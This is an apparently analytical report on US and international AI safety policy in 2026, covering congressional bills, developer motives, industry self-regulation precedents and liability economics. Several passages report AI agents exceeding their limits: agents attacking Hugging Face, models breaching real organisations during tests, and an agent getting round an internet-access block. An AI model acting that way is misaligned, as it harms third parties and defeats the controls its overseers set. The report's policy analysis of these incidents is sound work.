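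*Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that by 16 September the chance of legislation before the November elections had almost disappeared. On 29 September, Cruz and Klobuchar said that the talks were at a standstill (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). The same day, six technology executives signed a voluntary AI safety accord with President Trump. The theory predicts that firms will promise only modest measures when the threat of a law recedes. Lyon's account also fits, since Trump opposes regulation and may simply have preferred a weak tool.

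The AI Kill Switch Act is one of several other plans in the House. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026) reports that the bill would require developers to keep the ability to shut down their systems and let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. It covers systems that cost more than $100m in computing to train and earned at least $500m in the previous year, but excludes incidents during structured tests and systems that developers do not offer to others. The Hugging Face attack began during a test of an unreleased model, so the bill might not have covered it.

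A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further. It would bar the release of superintelligence and pause advanced development until a federal safety agency exists (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). If a ban would cost a developer $10bn, even a 1% chance of one has an expected cost of $100m. But voluntary safety measures can avert a ban only if the bill's supporters would settle for them. Sanders probably would not, since he told the Senate it was "insane" to keep building the technology.

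### After the November elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the elections. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, count at least 259 Democratic seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. In an exit poll cited by Crowell & Moring, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote.

Unpassed bills lapse when the new Congress meets in January, so the FRONTIER Act's sponsors would have to reintroduce it. The new Democratic majorities will still need Republican help. Ending debate in the Senate usually takes 60 votes, so Democrats would need four Republicans even if every Democrat agreed. To override a veto, they would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

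Suppose, for illustration, that a bill had a 10% chance of passing the old Congress and, if it passed, an 80% chance of being signed by Trump, because Republicans would have shaped it. The chance of a law was then 8%. If a bill has a 50% chance of passing the new Congress but only a 30% chance of surviving Trump's opposition, the chance of a law is 15%. The developer in the example would accept a voluntary level of up to 3.9, compared with 2.8 before. If Democrats also raised the standard from 10 to 14, it would accept up to 5.4. The election may therefore increase the threat as much by making stricter bills possible as by making a law more likely.

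According to AP, there was no clear consensus as of 4 December on what a final law should contain. Leading proposals included federal safety standards, independent evaluation and compulsory incident reports. Lawmakers also disagreed about whether a federal law should override state laws (preemption).

The FRONTIER Act's sponsors are already divided over preemption. As introduced, the bill would stop states from imposing new transparency, auditing and incident-reporting duties on developers. On 19 November, Trahan proposed "floor preemption", which would override weaker state laws but let stricter ones stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). Lau and colleagues cite a *Politico* report that she might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. The new version would also require disclosures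 and audits when developers use AI models to build their successors. Three other House members, from both parties, have outlined a competing bill.

States may act sooner than Congress. Democrats won six more governorships, for a total of 30, and took full control of six more states. The White House can discourage Republican states from following Democratic ones. In February it told Utah's Senate leader that a state AI safety bill was "unfixable", and the bill died after passing a House committee without dissent, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

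### Why do developers ask for regulation?

Some developers are asking for laws, which seems odd if voluntary commitments help them avoid laws. OpenAI called for mandatory national rules in September, and Anthropic shared a draft bill with members of Congress in October.

Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft that would require developers to test their models, publish safety plans, report major incidents and admit outside evaluators. It would apply to developers of very large models that earn more than $500m a year from AI or spend more than $1bn a year on AI research. These thresholds come from a framework Anthropic published in June. The government could block a model over about the same scale of harm as under the FRONTIER Act, but it would first have to persuade a federal judge. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could suspend the model and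 the developer would then have to challenge the order.

One explanation is that developers want to bind their rivals. The two racing developers in the earlier example would each earn more if a law made both cautious. Anthropic's conduct partly fits this explanation, because Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which is 46 to 76 days longer than the one Anthropic already observes. But he proposed this in an essay after the draft bill had reached Congress, and Baker Botts lists no such wait among the draft's contents. A revised draft that included the wait would be better evidence of the company's intentions than the essay is.

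Developers may also want a federal law because it would override state laws. Suppose the states have a 50% chance of imposing the standard of 10, at an expected cost of $50m. A developer would then prefer a guaranteed federal standard of up to 7.1 if it displaced the state rules. The calculation is the same as for a voluntary promise, except that the developer offers to accept a milder law. Differing state laws would add costs. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, told the conference described in Keith (2026), *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, that preemption "for its own sake is not really an objective" and that the industry wants a consistent national standard. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, is more critical in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, saying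 the June draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling".

Anthropic's draft would override some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. But much of its language comes from California's laws, so Anthropic is not simply trying to avoid California's requirements.

A developer might also support a rule because it hurts competitors more. As Steven Salop and David Scheffman explain in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983), a firm can profit from a change that raises its own costs if the change raises its rivals' costs by more. Suppose a safety rule costs two AI companies $50m a year each. The smaller one makes only $40m a year in profit, so it closes, and its customers bring the larger one another $80m a year in profit. After the $50m cost of the rule, the larger company is $30m a year better off.

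The federal bills make it difficult for a large developer to use regulation to burden start-ups. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office said when announcing the FRONTIER Act that its spending thresholds would spare smaller innovators needless red tape. But a large developer could still burden mid-sized rivals. Anthropic's draft would require outside evaluation of every covered developer, while the FRONTIER Act would require continuing assessment only of those with revenue above $5bn and at least $10bn of spending. The wider coverage could raise smaller competitors' costs. Anthropic could equally have proposed it because it believes a company with $1bn of revenue can build a dangerous model, so this evidence does not establish its motive.

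George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often acquire regulation and that it operates mainly for their benefit, an outcome economists call capture. A few companies with billions at stake have more reason to influence a rule than millions of citizens with a little at stake each. A law that looks strict may still favour the industry in its details. In Anthropic's draft, the high threshold for blocking a model and the need for a judge's approval would both protect developers. Under the FRONTIER Act, the largest developers would hire the organisations that assess them, which would give those organisations a reason to be lenient. The bill's drafters seem to have anticipated this, since the bill requires a yearly report to Congress on whether the assessors are independent of the industry.

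These motives predict different reactions to changes in a bill:

| Main motive | Reaction if stricter state laws stay in force | What else the developer should want |
|---|---|---|
| Binding rivals | Keeps supporting the bill | Penalties large enough to restrain every developer, including itself |
| Overriding state laws | Withdraws support | A federal duty cheaper than the state laws it replaces |
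| Raising rivals' costs | Keeps supporting the bill | Duties it already meets, with few exemptions for competitors |
| Capture | Opposes the bill if states are harder to influence | Narrow powers and inspectors who depend on developers |

Trahan's change to the FRONTIER Act offers a good test of how much developers value preemption. If they supported the original version but oppose a similar one that leaves stricter state laws standing, preemption was probably an important part of the original's appeal. The test is imperfect because her version also adds audits, which developers could also object to.

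For now, the wish to bind rivals best explains why Amodei is asking for a speed limit that Anthropic could not safely adopt alone. Preemption better explains the trade association's position. OpenAI's call is harder to interpret. It came while senators were considering a bill that would have overridden state laws, and either motive would have led the company to ask for national rules. Capture can occur even when a developer sincerely wants regulation, because it will still tend to write rules that suit it.

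Share prices could provide evidence that doesn't depend on what executives say. If news that a bill was likely to pass raised the value of large developers and lowered that of smaller ones, investors would seem to expect the bill to burden smaller developers more. But neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had publicly traded shares when the Senate talks collapsed in September, and AI is only part of Alphabet's and Meta's business. Lobbying records will help less, because American law makes companies disclose how much they spend and which bills they lobby on, but not which side they take.

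## Have voluntary safety programmes changed what companies do?

Researchers can sometimes measure whether joining a voluntary programme changed a company's behaviour, even when nobody knows why it joined. The best-studied case is Responsible Care, the American chemical industry's programme. American plants must report their toxic emissions to the government whether or not their owners are members, so economists can compare members' emissions with those of non-members.

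### Responsible Care

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) describes how the chemical industry's American trade association responded to bad public opinion by starting Responsible Care in 1989. Members had to follow codes on matters such as pollution and plant safety. According to Jennifer Nash, trade associations rarely impose such codes, because firms can enjoy benefits such as lobbying without joining. The exceptions are industries that the public considers unsafe or untrustworthy.

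For the first decade, members assessed their own progress, and the association did not expel anyone for falling short. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the codes worked anyway. They took government data on toxic releases from the late 1980s to the mid-1990s, weighted each chemical by its toxicity, and compared each plant's emissions with those expected for its size and line of business. Firms that joined tended to pollute more than this benchmark. After joining, they improved no faster than non-members and, if anything, more slowly.

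The industry could still truthfully report progress. Lenox told Duke's student newspaper that the whole industry was becoming cleaner, mainly because of public pressure and more efficient production (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, The Duke Chronicle, 2002). If members cut their emissions by 40% while non-members cut theirs by 45%, the association could announce the 40% as a success even though its members had made less progress than non-members.

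King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions. But members might have improved slowly for reasons unrelated to the programme, such as owning older plants that were expensive to clean up. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to rule this out with data on 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001. They predicted each firm's chance of joining, partly from the characteristics of its other plants, which should not directly affect pollution at the plant they were studying. They then tested whether plants with a higher predicted chance of membership polluted more.

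Membership in Responsible Care raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16%, compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution across the whole sample was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase was equivalent to losing roughly three and a half years of ordinary progress. The method is weaker if careless managers run all of a firm's plants badly, because the firm's other plants would then be informative about the plant being studied. Still, two studies using different methods found that Responsible Care did not reduce pollution in its early years.

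The same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, found a much more favourable result for accidents. *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* puts the cost of accidents in the American chemical industry at $3bn to $5bn a year. The version published in 2013 estimates that membership cut accidents by roughly 70%. Accidents are rare, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

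The same programme may have reduced accidents but not pollution because firms bear more of the harm from accidents. An explosion destroys a firm's own equipment and injures its own workers, so the firm gains by adopting better practices once other members show it how. Most of the harm from toxic emissions falls on the neighbours. If so, voluntary programmes help firms do what was already in their interest, but cannot make them pay for an externality. Another possible reason is that accidents are harder to hide from other members than slow progress in cutting emissions.

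Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) report that some economists find voluntary programmes in general quite effective, while others, "with equal conviction", find them useless or harmful. Some favourable results concern a different programme, in which the Environmental Protection Agency asked firms to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals. A government agency may be more persuasive than a trade association because it can write new rules.

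Responsible Care later became stricter. By 2002 the association was replacing its codes with a new management system and a security programme that outsiders would verify. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, a study of chemical accidents, reports that in 2005 the association made independent certification compulsory for every member. Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* cites a federal report that credits King and Lenox's research with helping the programme to improve. In the same piece, King writes that effective programmes usually have impartial checks on compliance and discipline their members through pressure groups or the threat of regulation. Cunningham (1994), in *Policing Pollution*, had also blamed the programme's weaknesses on collective action problems, because each firm shares in the industry's better reputation whether or not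 it pays for improvements.

### Does the threat of expulsion attract better members?

A voluntary programme can suffer from adverse selection, as an insurance fund can. Suppose membership is worth $5m a year to a chemical firm because customers and neighbours trust it more. Following the code costs a clean firm $2m a year and a dirty firm $12m. If nobody checks, the dirty firm joins, ignores the code and gains $5m. As customers learn that members are no better than other firms, the value of membership falls to $1m. Clean firms that follow the code now lose $1m a year, so they leave, while dirty firms stay because membership costs them nothing.

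If the programme reliably expels members that break the code, the dirty firm would have to spend $12m to gain $5m, so it stays out. Membership remains worth $5m, and the clean firm stays in. Lenox and Nash (2003), in *Industry Self-Regulation and Adverse Selection*, compared programmes run by four American trade associations and found a similar pattern. Responsible Care attracted firms that polluted more than others in their industry, while programmes with explicit sanctions such as expulsion were more likely to attract cleaner ones. The sample is very small, and the industries differed in many ways besides their programmes' rules on expulsion.

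A voluntary safety programme for frontier AI has limited value if it attracts only careful developers. The programme can warn customers to avoid a reckless developer by expelling it, but the developer's models remain as dangerous as before unless a regulator, insurer or cloud provider then acts.

### How nuclear operators policed one another

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is the usual example of self-regulation that worked. American utilities founded it in 1979, a few months after the Three Mile Island accident, and every company that ran a nuclear plant joined. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the main study of INPO, takes its title from the industry's belief that one more serious accident at any plant could shut them all down.

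INPO sends a team of about 20 people, some borrowed from other utilities, to each plant roughly every two years. The team spends about two weeks watching how staff operate and maintain the plant, and INPO then grades it. INPO keeps the grades from the public, but it told the industry's chief executives about them at a yearly meeting. An executive whose plant had done badly therefore had to face the people whose businesses that plant endangered.

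Rees argues that peer pressure worked partly because others could punish a utility that ignored it. The industry's mutual insurer, which covers damage to the plants themselves, expected its members to belong to INPO and took INPO's findings into account. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission could fine an operator or close its plant. Rees calls the regulator a gorilla in the closet because utilities were all aware of it, even though INPO rarely had to mention it.

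The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the US nuclear industry's own safety body, criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years. It could not force the company to fix the problem, and its criticism had little effect until the regulator acted. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then wrote to the owner's leadership, blaming the company's management, and both the chairman and the president soon left.

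American plants became more reliable. Emergency automatic shutdowns fell from about seven a year per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two by the early 1990s. How much of this INPO caused is harder to determine. Every operator belonged to it, so economists cannot compare members with non-members as they can for Responsible Care, and the NRC tightened its own rules in the same years. Rees relies instead on interviews and detailed histories, which can show how INPO influenced a company but not what would have happened without it.

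Nuclear operators also had less to lose from cooperating than AI developers do. Most sold electricity in their own territory at prices set by state regulators, so they did not lose customers by teaching each other how to run reactors safely. An AI developer that invites a competitor's engineers to inspect its training methods might lose its lead. An operator that wanted to avoid INPO also still needed a licence from the NRC to run a reactor, whereas no American developer needs a licence to train a frontier model.

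### Scoring AI companies on their promises

In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. The commitments included testing models before release, protecting unreleased models from theft, and reporting publicly on what models could and could not do. Nine more companies had joined by July 2024.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses a detailed rubric based on the commitments to score all 16 companies on their public conduct. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over half. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy. The average score there was 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

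These figures measure disclosure as well as conduct. A company that keeps every promise but publishes evidence for only half of them gets the same score as one that keeps half and publishes evidence for all of those. The gap between disclosure and conduct is probably largest for security, because describing defences in public can help attackers. A company that scores zero there may have done nothing, or it may have had good reason not to publish what it did. The scores also cannot show whether the commitments changed what companies did, because companies might have tested their models anyway.

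At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, companies agreed to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025. Each framework would say which risks were intolerable, and the company would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that level. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published such frameworks before the Seoul summit. By late 2025 nine more companies had done so, bringing the total to 12 of the 20 companies that eventually signed. The commitment probably contributed to this increase, because it set a deadline and anyone could see which companies had missed it.

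The frameworks are not very demanding. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded all 12 on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%. Most companies did not state in numbers how much risk they would accept, or say which capabilities would make them pause development. Without these details, nobody can tell when a company has reached an intolerable risk, or whether it has kept its promise to stop there.

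This standard is stricter than anything the companies agreed to in Seoul, so a score of 35% does not mean that a company broke two-thirds of its promises. A document's grade is also weak evidence of what engineers do, because a company could follow a vague framework carefully or ignore a precise one.

Companies have faced few consequences for breaking voluntary safety commitments. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but published the model's safety information weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google disputed the charge, and there was no body to rule on it.

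### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic made the best-known promise of this kind in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023. It promised to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

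Anthropic's reason was that stopping alone might make the world less safe, because if careful developers paused while others continued, those with the weakest safeguards would set the pace of development. It replaced the old pledge with a promise to publish "Frontier Safety Roadmaps", which set out its planned safety work, and "Risk Reports", which assess the dangers of its models.

The argument is reasonable, and in models of competing developers, too, restraint often depends on what rivals do. But Anthropic's rivals were also racing in 2023, so it made the original promise knowing that it might have to stop alone. The promise lasted about two and a half years. Anthropic withdrew it as competition intensified, and faced no penalty for doing so. OpenAI had already said in April 2025 that it might relax its own requirements if another developer released a dangerous system without comparable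 safeguards.

Anthropic now decides for itself whether its lead is significant. A developer that is slightly ahead can always say that its lead is too small, and one that is behind has no obligation to pause. But a promise that a company will keep under some conditions may be worth more than one it will abandon under pressure. Outsiders can also learn more from regular risk reports than from a pledge that nobody has yet had to test.

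### The pauses of 2026

Later that year, OpenAI and Anthropic both interrupted their work although no law specific to AI safety had forced them to.

| When | What the company stopped | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI stopped deployment-focused training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August | OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July |
| August | Anthropic halted outside cyber evaluations and, for several weeks, training in its riskier environments | Its models had breached real organisations during misconfigured tests |
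| September | OpenAI stopped other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | On 20 September an agent had got round a block on internet access |
| September | OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | The model had not reliably kept to its authorised tasks in internal tests |

OpenAI gives the dates of the August pauses in *Path to Astra* (2026), and Anthropic describes its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The "environments" that Anthropic paused are simulated tasks in which a model learns by trial and error. Accounts of OpenAI's September pause differ. The Press Trust of India, citing OpenAI's report, traced it to the agent that evaded the internet block, while the Associated Press linked it to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. The Wall Street Journal first reported the shelved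 release, according to Reuters.

These were real sacrifices. For a developer three months ahead of its nearest rival, two weeks is about 15% of the lead. A company that cared only about speed would have fixed the faulty test and carried on training.

But all of these decisions followed failures. The pauses in August came after OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had broken into other organisations' systems. OpenAI came closest to acting in advance when it shelved a release, because it responded to its own tests before the public could use the model. But it also had a commercial reason to do so, since businesses do not want to buy an agent that exceeds its instructions. Anthropic's six-week delay to the initial training of its next model is better evidence that a developer will slow down for a danger that has not yet appeared.

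Expected regulation probably explains less. The theory of voluntary agreements predicts that developers trying to head off a law would have been most cautious in early September, when senators seemed close to agreeing on a bill. But OpenAI's broadest pause and the shelved release came after hopes for that bill had faded. A company might still have feared the next Congress, though, and engineers' decisions after an incident need not depend on the prospects for legislation.

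The government could also act under existing laws. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, was investigating several AI companies, and Senator Josh Hawley had opened a separate inquiry into the Hugging Face attack. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that the FTC was expected to demand documents and testimony from executives. A developer under investigation has good reason to stop its agents from breaking into anything else. To that extent the pauses were not purely voluntary, though no rule required the companies to stop training.

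The effect of reputation is difficult to separate from that of the incidents, because the incidents threatened the companies' reputations. OpenAI was seeking at least $30bn from investors in late September, and Anthropic was about to publish the documents for its share sale. Another break-in would have been expensive for either. If reputation was the main motive, companies would probably be more careful about failures that outsiders can detect. OpenAI could not easily have hidden the attack on Hugging Face, which disclosed it before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. That case is weak evidence of how a developer would respond to a worrying result that only its staff had seen.

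The companies also decided for themselves when it was safe to continue. A pause gives a company time to fix a problem, but it doesn't show outsiders that the problem has been fixed. OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August and began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days later. Less than three weeks after that, another agent escaped its restrictions. Nobody may have been able to foresee the escape, but no outsider had the authority to examine the new safeguards before training resumed.

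The incidents seem to be the main cause, reinforced by reputation and existing law. This resembles Responsible Care, where membership reduced explosions but not pollution. Developers restrain themselves when a failure is visible and they expect it to harm them. That gives less reason to expect restraint over a catastrophe that has never happened.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) describes four layers of control that companies should establish:

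- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they hack other systems
- an internal team that checks these controls and makes sure problems are fixed
- an independent external auditor that assesses whether the controls work
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from everyone else

The first layer is a response to the summer's incidents, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all disclosed that models had reached systems they should not have accessed. Many developers already had internal safety teams, as Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) points out, so the main additions are the auditor and the board committee. This is a stronger start than Responsible Care's, which made independent certification compulsory only after 16 years.

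The auditor's usefulness depends on its instructions, and the four layers, as reported, do not specify what standard it should apply, how much access it should have, or whether anyone outside the company will see its findings. An outsider could check that a company has hired an auditor but not what the auditor concluded. Baker Botts reports that some commentators also questioned how strict and clear the controls were.

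The accord sets no specific consequences for a breach. Baker Botts finds no formal enforcement mechanism, and Trump called the accord "morally binding". The companies agreed that it might make sense to turn the measures into law over time, but the accord does not support doing so immediately. Whether the FTC or a court could hold a company to such a public promise is a separate legal question.

Only six companies signed the accord, though it addresses everyone who trains or deploys frontier models. Crowell & Moring doubt whether the much larger number of businesses that deploy the models will follow it. The signatories promised to meet regularly to set safety standards, which could itself expose them to claims under competition law. Plaintiffs have already sued AI companies for allegedly coordinating to "pace" development. If a government imposed the same standards by law, the companies would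 avoid this risk.

In October, Trump followed up on the accord by creating a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials, which has until about the beginning of February 2027 (120 days) to report on AI's risks and opportunities. After its first meeting, its chairman, Jay Clayton, said the group had set out "a protocol and path" for implementing the accord, according to RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026). The group also asked the president's science advisers to examine cybersecurity, biosecurity and control of AI models.

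On 3 December, officials met the signatories again and agreed on dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that each company should form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce a process for its internal controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards should be in place by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet by then to review compliance.

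These deadlines make the accord much easier to check, as the deadline for publishing frameworks did for the Seoul commitments. If a company has no auditor in January, it will clearly have broken its word. But a company could meet every deadline with a lenient auditor and very low standards. The White House has also not said what it would do if a company missed a deadline. It could embarrass the company or withhold government contracts, though an administration that favours "self-policing" may be reluctant to do either.

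### The Dumfries House Principles

The Dumfries House Principles are even looser. King Charles III invited AI leaders to Dumfries House in Scotland in September 2026. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts private discussions between leaders, then held confidential talks on a set of principles and published them on 4 December. Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) lists participants from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon, along with people from government, universities and charities.

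It is unclear whether any company has formally agreed to the principles. Some press reports describe the companies as signatories, but the foundation mentions only people who contributed, and *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the text has no list of signatories. OpenAI's George Osborne publicly welcomed the principles, which is less than promising to follow them.

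Most of the ten principles are too general to test. One is that AI is an essential engine of human progress, and another is that prudence at the frontier is common sense. The notes under each principle are sometimes more definite. According to Thesis9's *Are the King's 'Machina Carta' AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026), one note is that anyone affected by a high-stakes decision about health, justice, education or security should be able to appeal to a human if AI played a part in the decision. A journalist could check whether a hospital's system offers such an appeal much more easily than whether a company had been prudent.

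Two passages are relevant to catastrophic risk. The first, quoted in The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026), states that "developers and deployers should share a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms". It doesn't define a proportionate share, so it leaves open how much of a $100bn accident a developer should pay for. The second concerns absolute limits on biological weapons, on AI systems that copy themselves without human control, and on attacks on critical systems. Infobae's *Google, Nvidia, OpenAI y Anthropic acordaron con el rey Carlos III* (2026) reports that these limits would require an international agreement, so the people who drafted the text concluded that voluntary commitments were not enough for the most serious dangers.

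The principles carry no penalties, and no organisation checks compliance. Thesis9 suggests that they could still be useful because campaigners and politicians can quote them when a company does the opposite. That pressure depends on knowing what was promised and who promised it, and the Dumfries text makes neither very clear. The foundation does not claim more, since it states that the aim is not to prescribe a regulatory system.

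The computer scientist Stuart Russell welcomed the principles but said recent cyberattacks showed that companies could not go on deciding alone what happens. Associated Press' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to use Britain's G20 presidency to negotiate a global agreement on AI, which leaders would ratify at a summit in Manchester in November 2027. Burnham has reportedly said that date may be too late.

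## What do compulsory standards achieve, and where do they fail?

Most of the pauses of 2026 came after a model had broken into someone's systems. A compulsory standard applies before anyone suffers harm. But developers face some legal pressure even without a standard, because anyone they harm can sue. According to an article in Lawfare, American negligence law requires frontier developers to take reasonable care towards everyone their systems foreseeably endanger. The case for a standard therefore depends on what it adds to the threat of a lawsuit.

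### Rules before an accident or lawsuits after it

Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, names four considerations for choosing between the two: who knows more about the risk, whether those who cause harm can pay for it, whether they might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. (The journal version appeared in 1984.)

Lawsuits work well when firms understand their own risks better than officials do, because a firm that expects to pay for its accidents will use what it knows. A frontier developer knows its models better than a regulator does, but it may know less about the people who would misuse them. An intelligence agency might learn that a terrorist group wants help with a virus, which the developer could not discover by testing its model. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, allows for this by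 dividing the possible harm into a part that only the firm knows and a part that only the regulator knows. If firms underestimate the regulator's part, they will take too little care even under the threat of a lawsuit. A standard can correct that mistake, and it can also correct for managers' overconfidence.

Regulation has one advantage over liability, at least for catastrophes, because a developer has to obey a testing rule even if it could not pay for the harm.

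A developer may also escape a lawsuit. Victims of a cyberattack may never learn which model the attackers used, or each may lose too little to bother suing. Shavell (2008), in *liability for accidents*, explains that courts could make up for this by raising damages. If victims successfully sue over only one accident in four, an award of four times the harm restores the developer's incentive to take care. But a developer with $20bn of assets can pay four times the harm only if the harm is $5bn or less, so the remedy fails for the worst accidents.

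Lawsuits usually cost less to administer than inspections, because they cost nothing until something goes wrong, while inspectors must be paid every year. That advantage may be small for frontier AI because there are few developers. Shavell cites estimates that the legal system spends a dollar or more for every dollar that a victim receives. If overseeing five developers costs $100m a year, and each has a 1% yearly chance of losing a $2bn lawsuit, expected damages are $100m a year and expected legal costs are about the same, although a very large case might cost less for each dollar awarded.

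Together, these considerations favour lawsuits over bad legal advice or a faulty booking system, and regulation to prevent an engineered pandemic. Shavell thought the law already followed this pattern, with lawsuits handling ordinary accidents and regulators closely controlling major hazards to health and the environment.

Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung argue that lawsuits should mostly fill gaps until governments regulate AI properly. Weil replies that lawsuits deserve a larger role because liability deals directly with the central problem, that developers do not bear the risks they create. This is a good reason to keep lawsuits, but the punitive damages Weil proposes for catastrophic risk would require courts to know about as much as a regulator. In a longer article, Ramakrishnan gives negligence law a qualified defence and expects it to be the main legal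 check on developers while regulation remains "anemic".

### Why both together can beat either alone

In Shavell's formal model, a firm facing only lawsuits chooses its spending on care, x, to minimise

x + p(x)·q·min(L, A)

This is the judgment-proof firm's calculation from the basic model of care, with q included as the probability that victims sue. The regulator cannot observe how much harm each firm could do, so it sets a single standard suited to a firm of average risk. Safer firms then spend too much on care, and more dangerous firms spend too little.

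Suppose that a developer spending x million dollars a year on care has a yearly accident probability of 0.1/x, so that $10m of care leaves a 1% chance. A start-up with $40m of assets could cause $1bn of harm. A large developer could cause $49bn of harm and pay for all of it. Ideally the start-up would spend $10m and the large developer $70m. A regulator who knows only that the average harm is $25bn would make both spend $50m. (Shavell gives all firms the same assets, but the reasoning is similar.)

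| Regime | Start-up's care | Large developer's care | Care plus expected harm, both developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits only | $2m | $70m | $192m |
| Standard of $50m only | $50m | $50m | $200m |
| Lawsuits plus a standard of $10m | $10m | $70m | $160m |

Combining a safety standard with liability works because the standard restrains start-ups, which have little to lose in court, while the threat of a lawsuit pushes large developers well beyond the legal minimum. The regulator can therefore set a lower standard than it would need without lawsuits.

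But if the large developer had only $1bn to lose, lawsuits would make it spend just $10m. The best standard would go back up to $50m, and lawsuits would add nothing. Shavell proves that this happens whenever firms expect to pay for only a small part of the harm, which is true of any developer facing a large enough catastrophe.

*Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson, 1990) gives another reason to use both liability and regulation. Firms cannot be sure what a court will consider negligent. Suppose each month of testing costs a developer $100m, and there is a 60% chance that a court would be satisfied with one month and a 40% chance that it would demand three.

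| Months of testing | Expected harm | Testing plus expected harm | Developer's expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $420m | $420m | $420m |
| 1 | $280m | $380m | $212m |
| 2 | $160m | $360m | $264m |
| 3 | $90m | $390m | $300m |

Two months of testing would be best for society, but the developer tests for one and risks being sued. A legal minimum of two months corrects this. Kolstad and colleagues add that the minimum should be lower than it would be without lawsuits, presumably because the developer can still be sued after meeting it. *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (Ewerhart and Schmitz, 1998) later completed the argument by adding a mild assumption.

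Uncertainty can also make a developer too cautious. If the chance that a court would demand three months of testing rose to 80%, the developer would test for all three, and a minimum standard could not prevent this. *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* (Schwartzstein and Shleifer, 2013) argues that unpredictable courts discourage useful activity. The paper proposes that firms that meet a safety standard face smaller penalties or, in some situations, no liability at all. With full protection after two months, the developer would stop at two. This helps only if the regulator has chosen the right standard, because a protected developer has no financial reason to exceed it.

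### A fixed standard or a fee?

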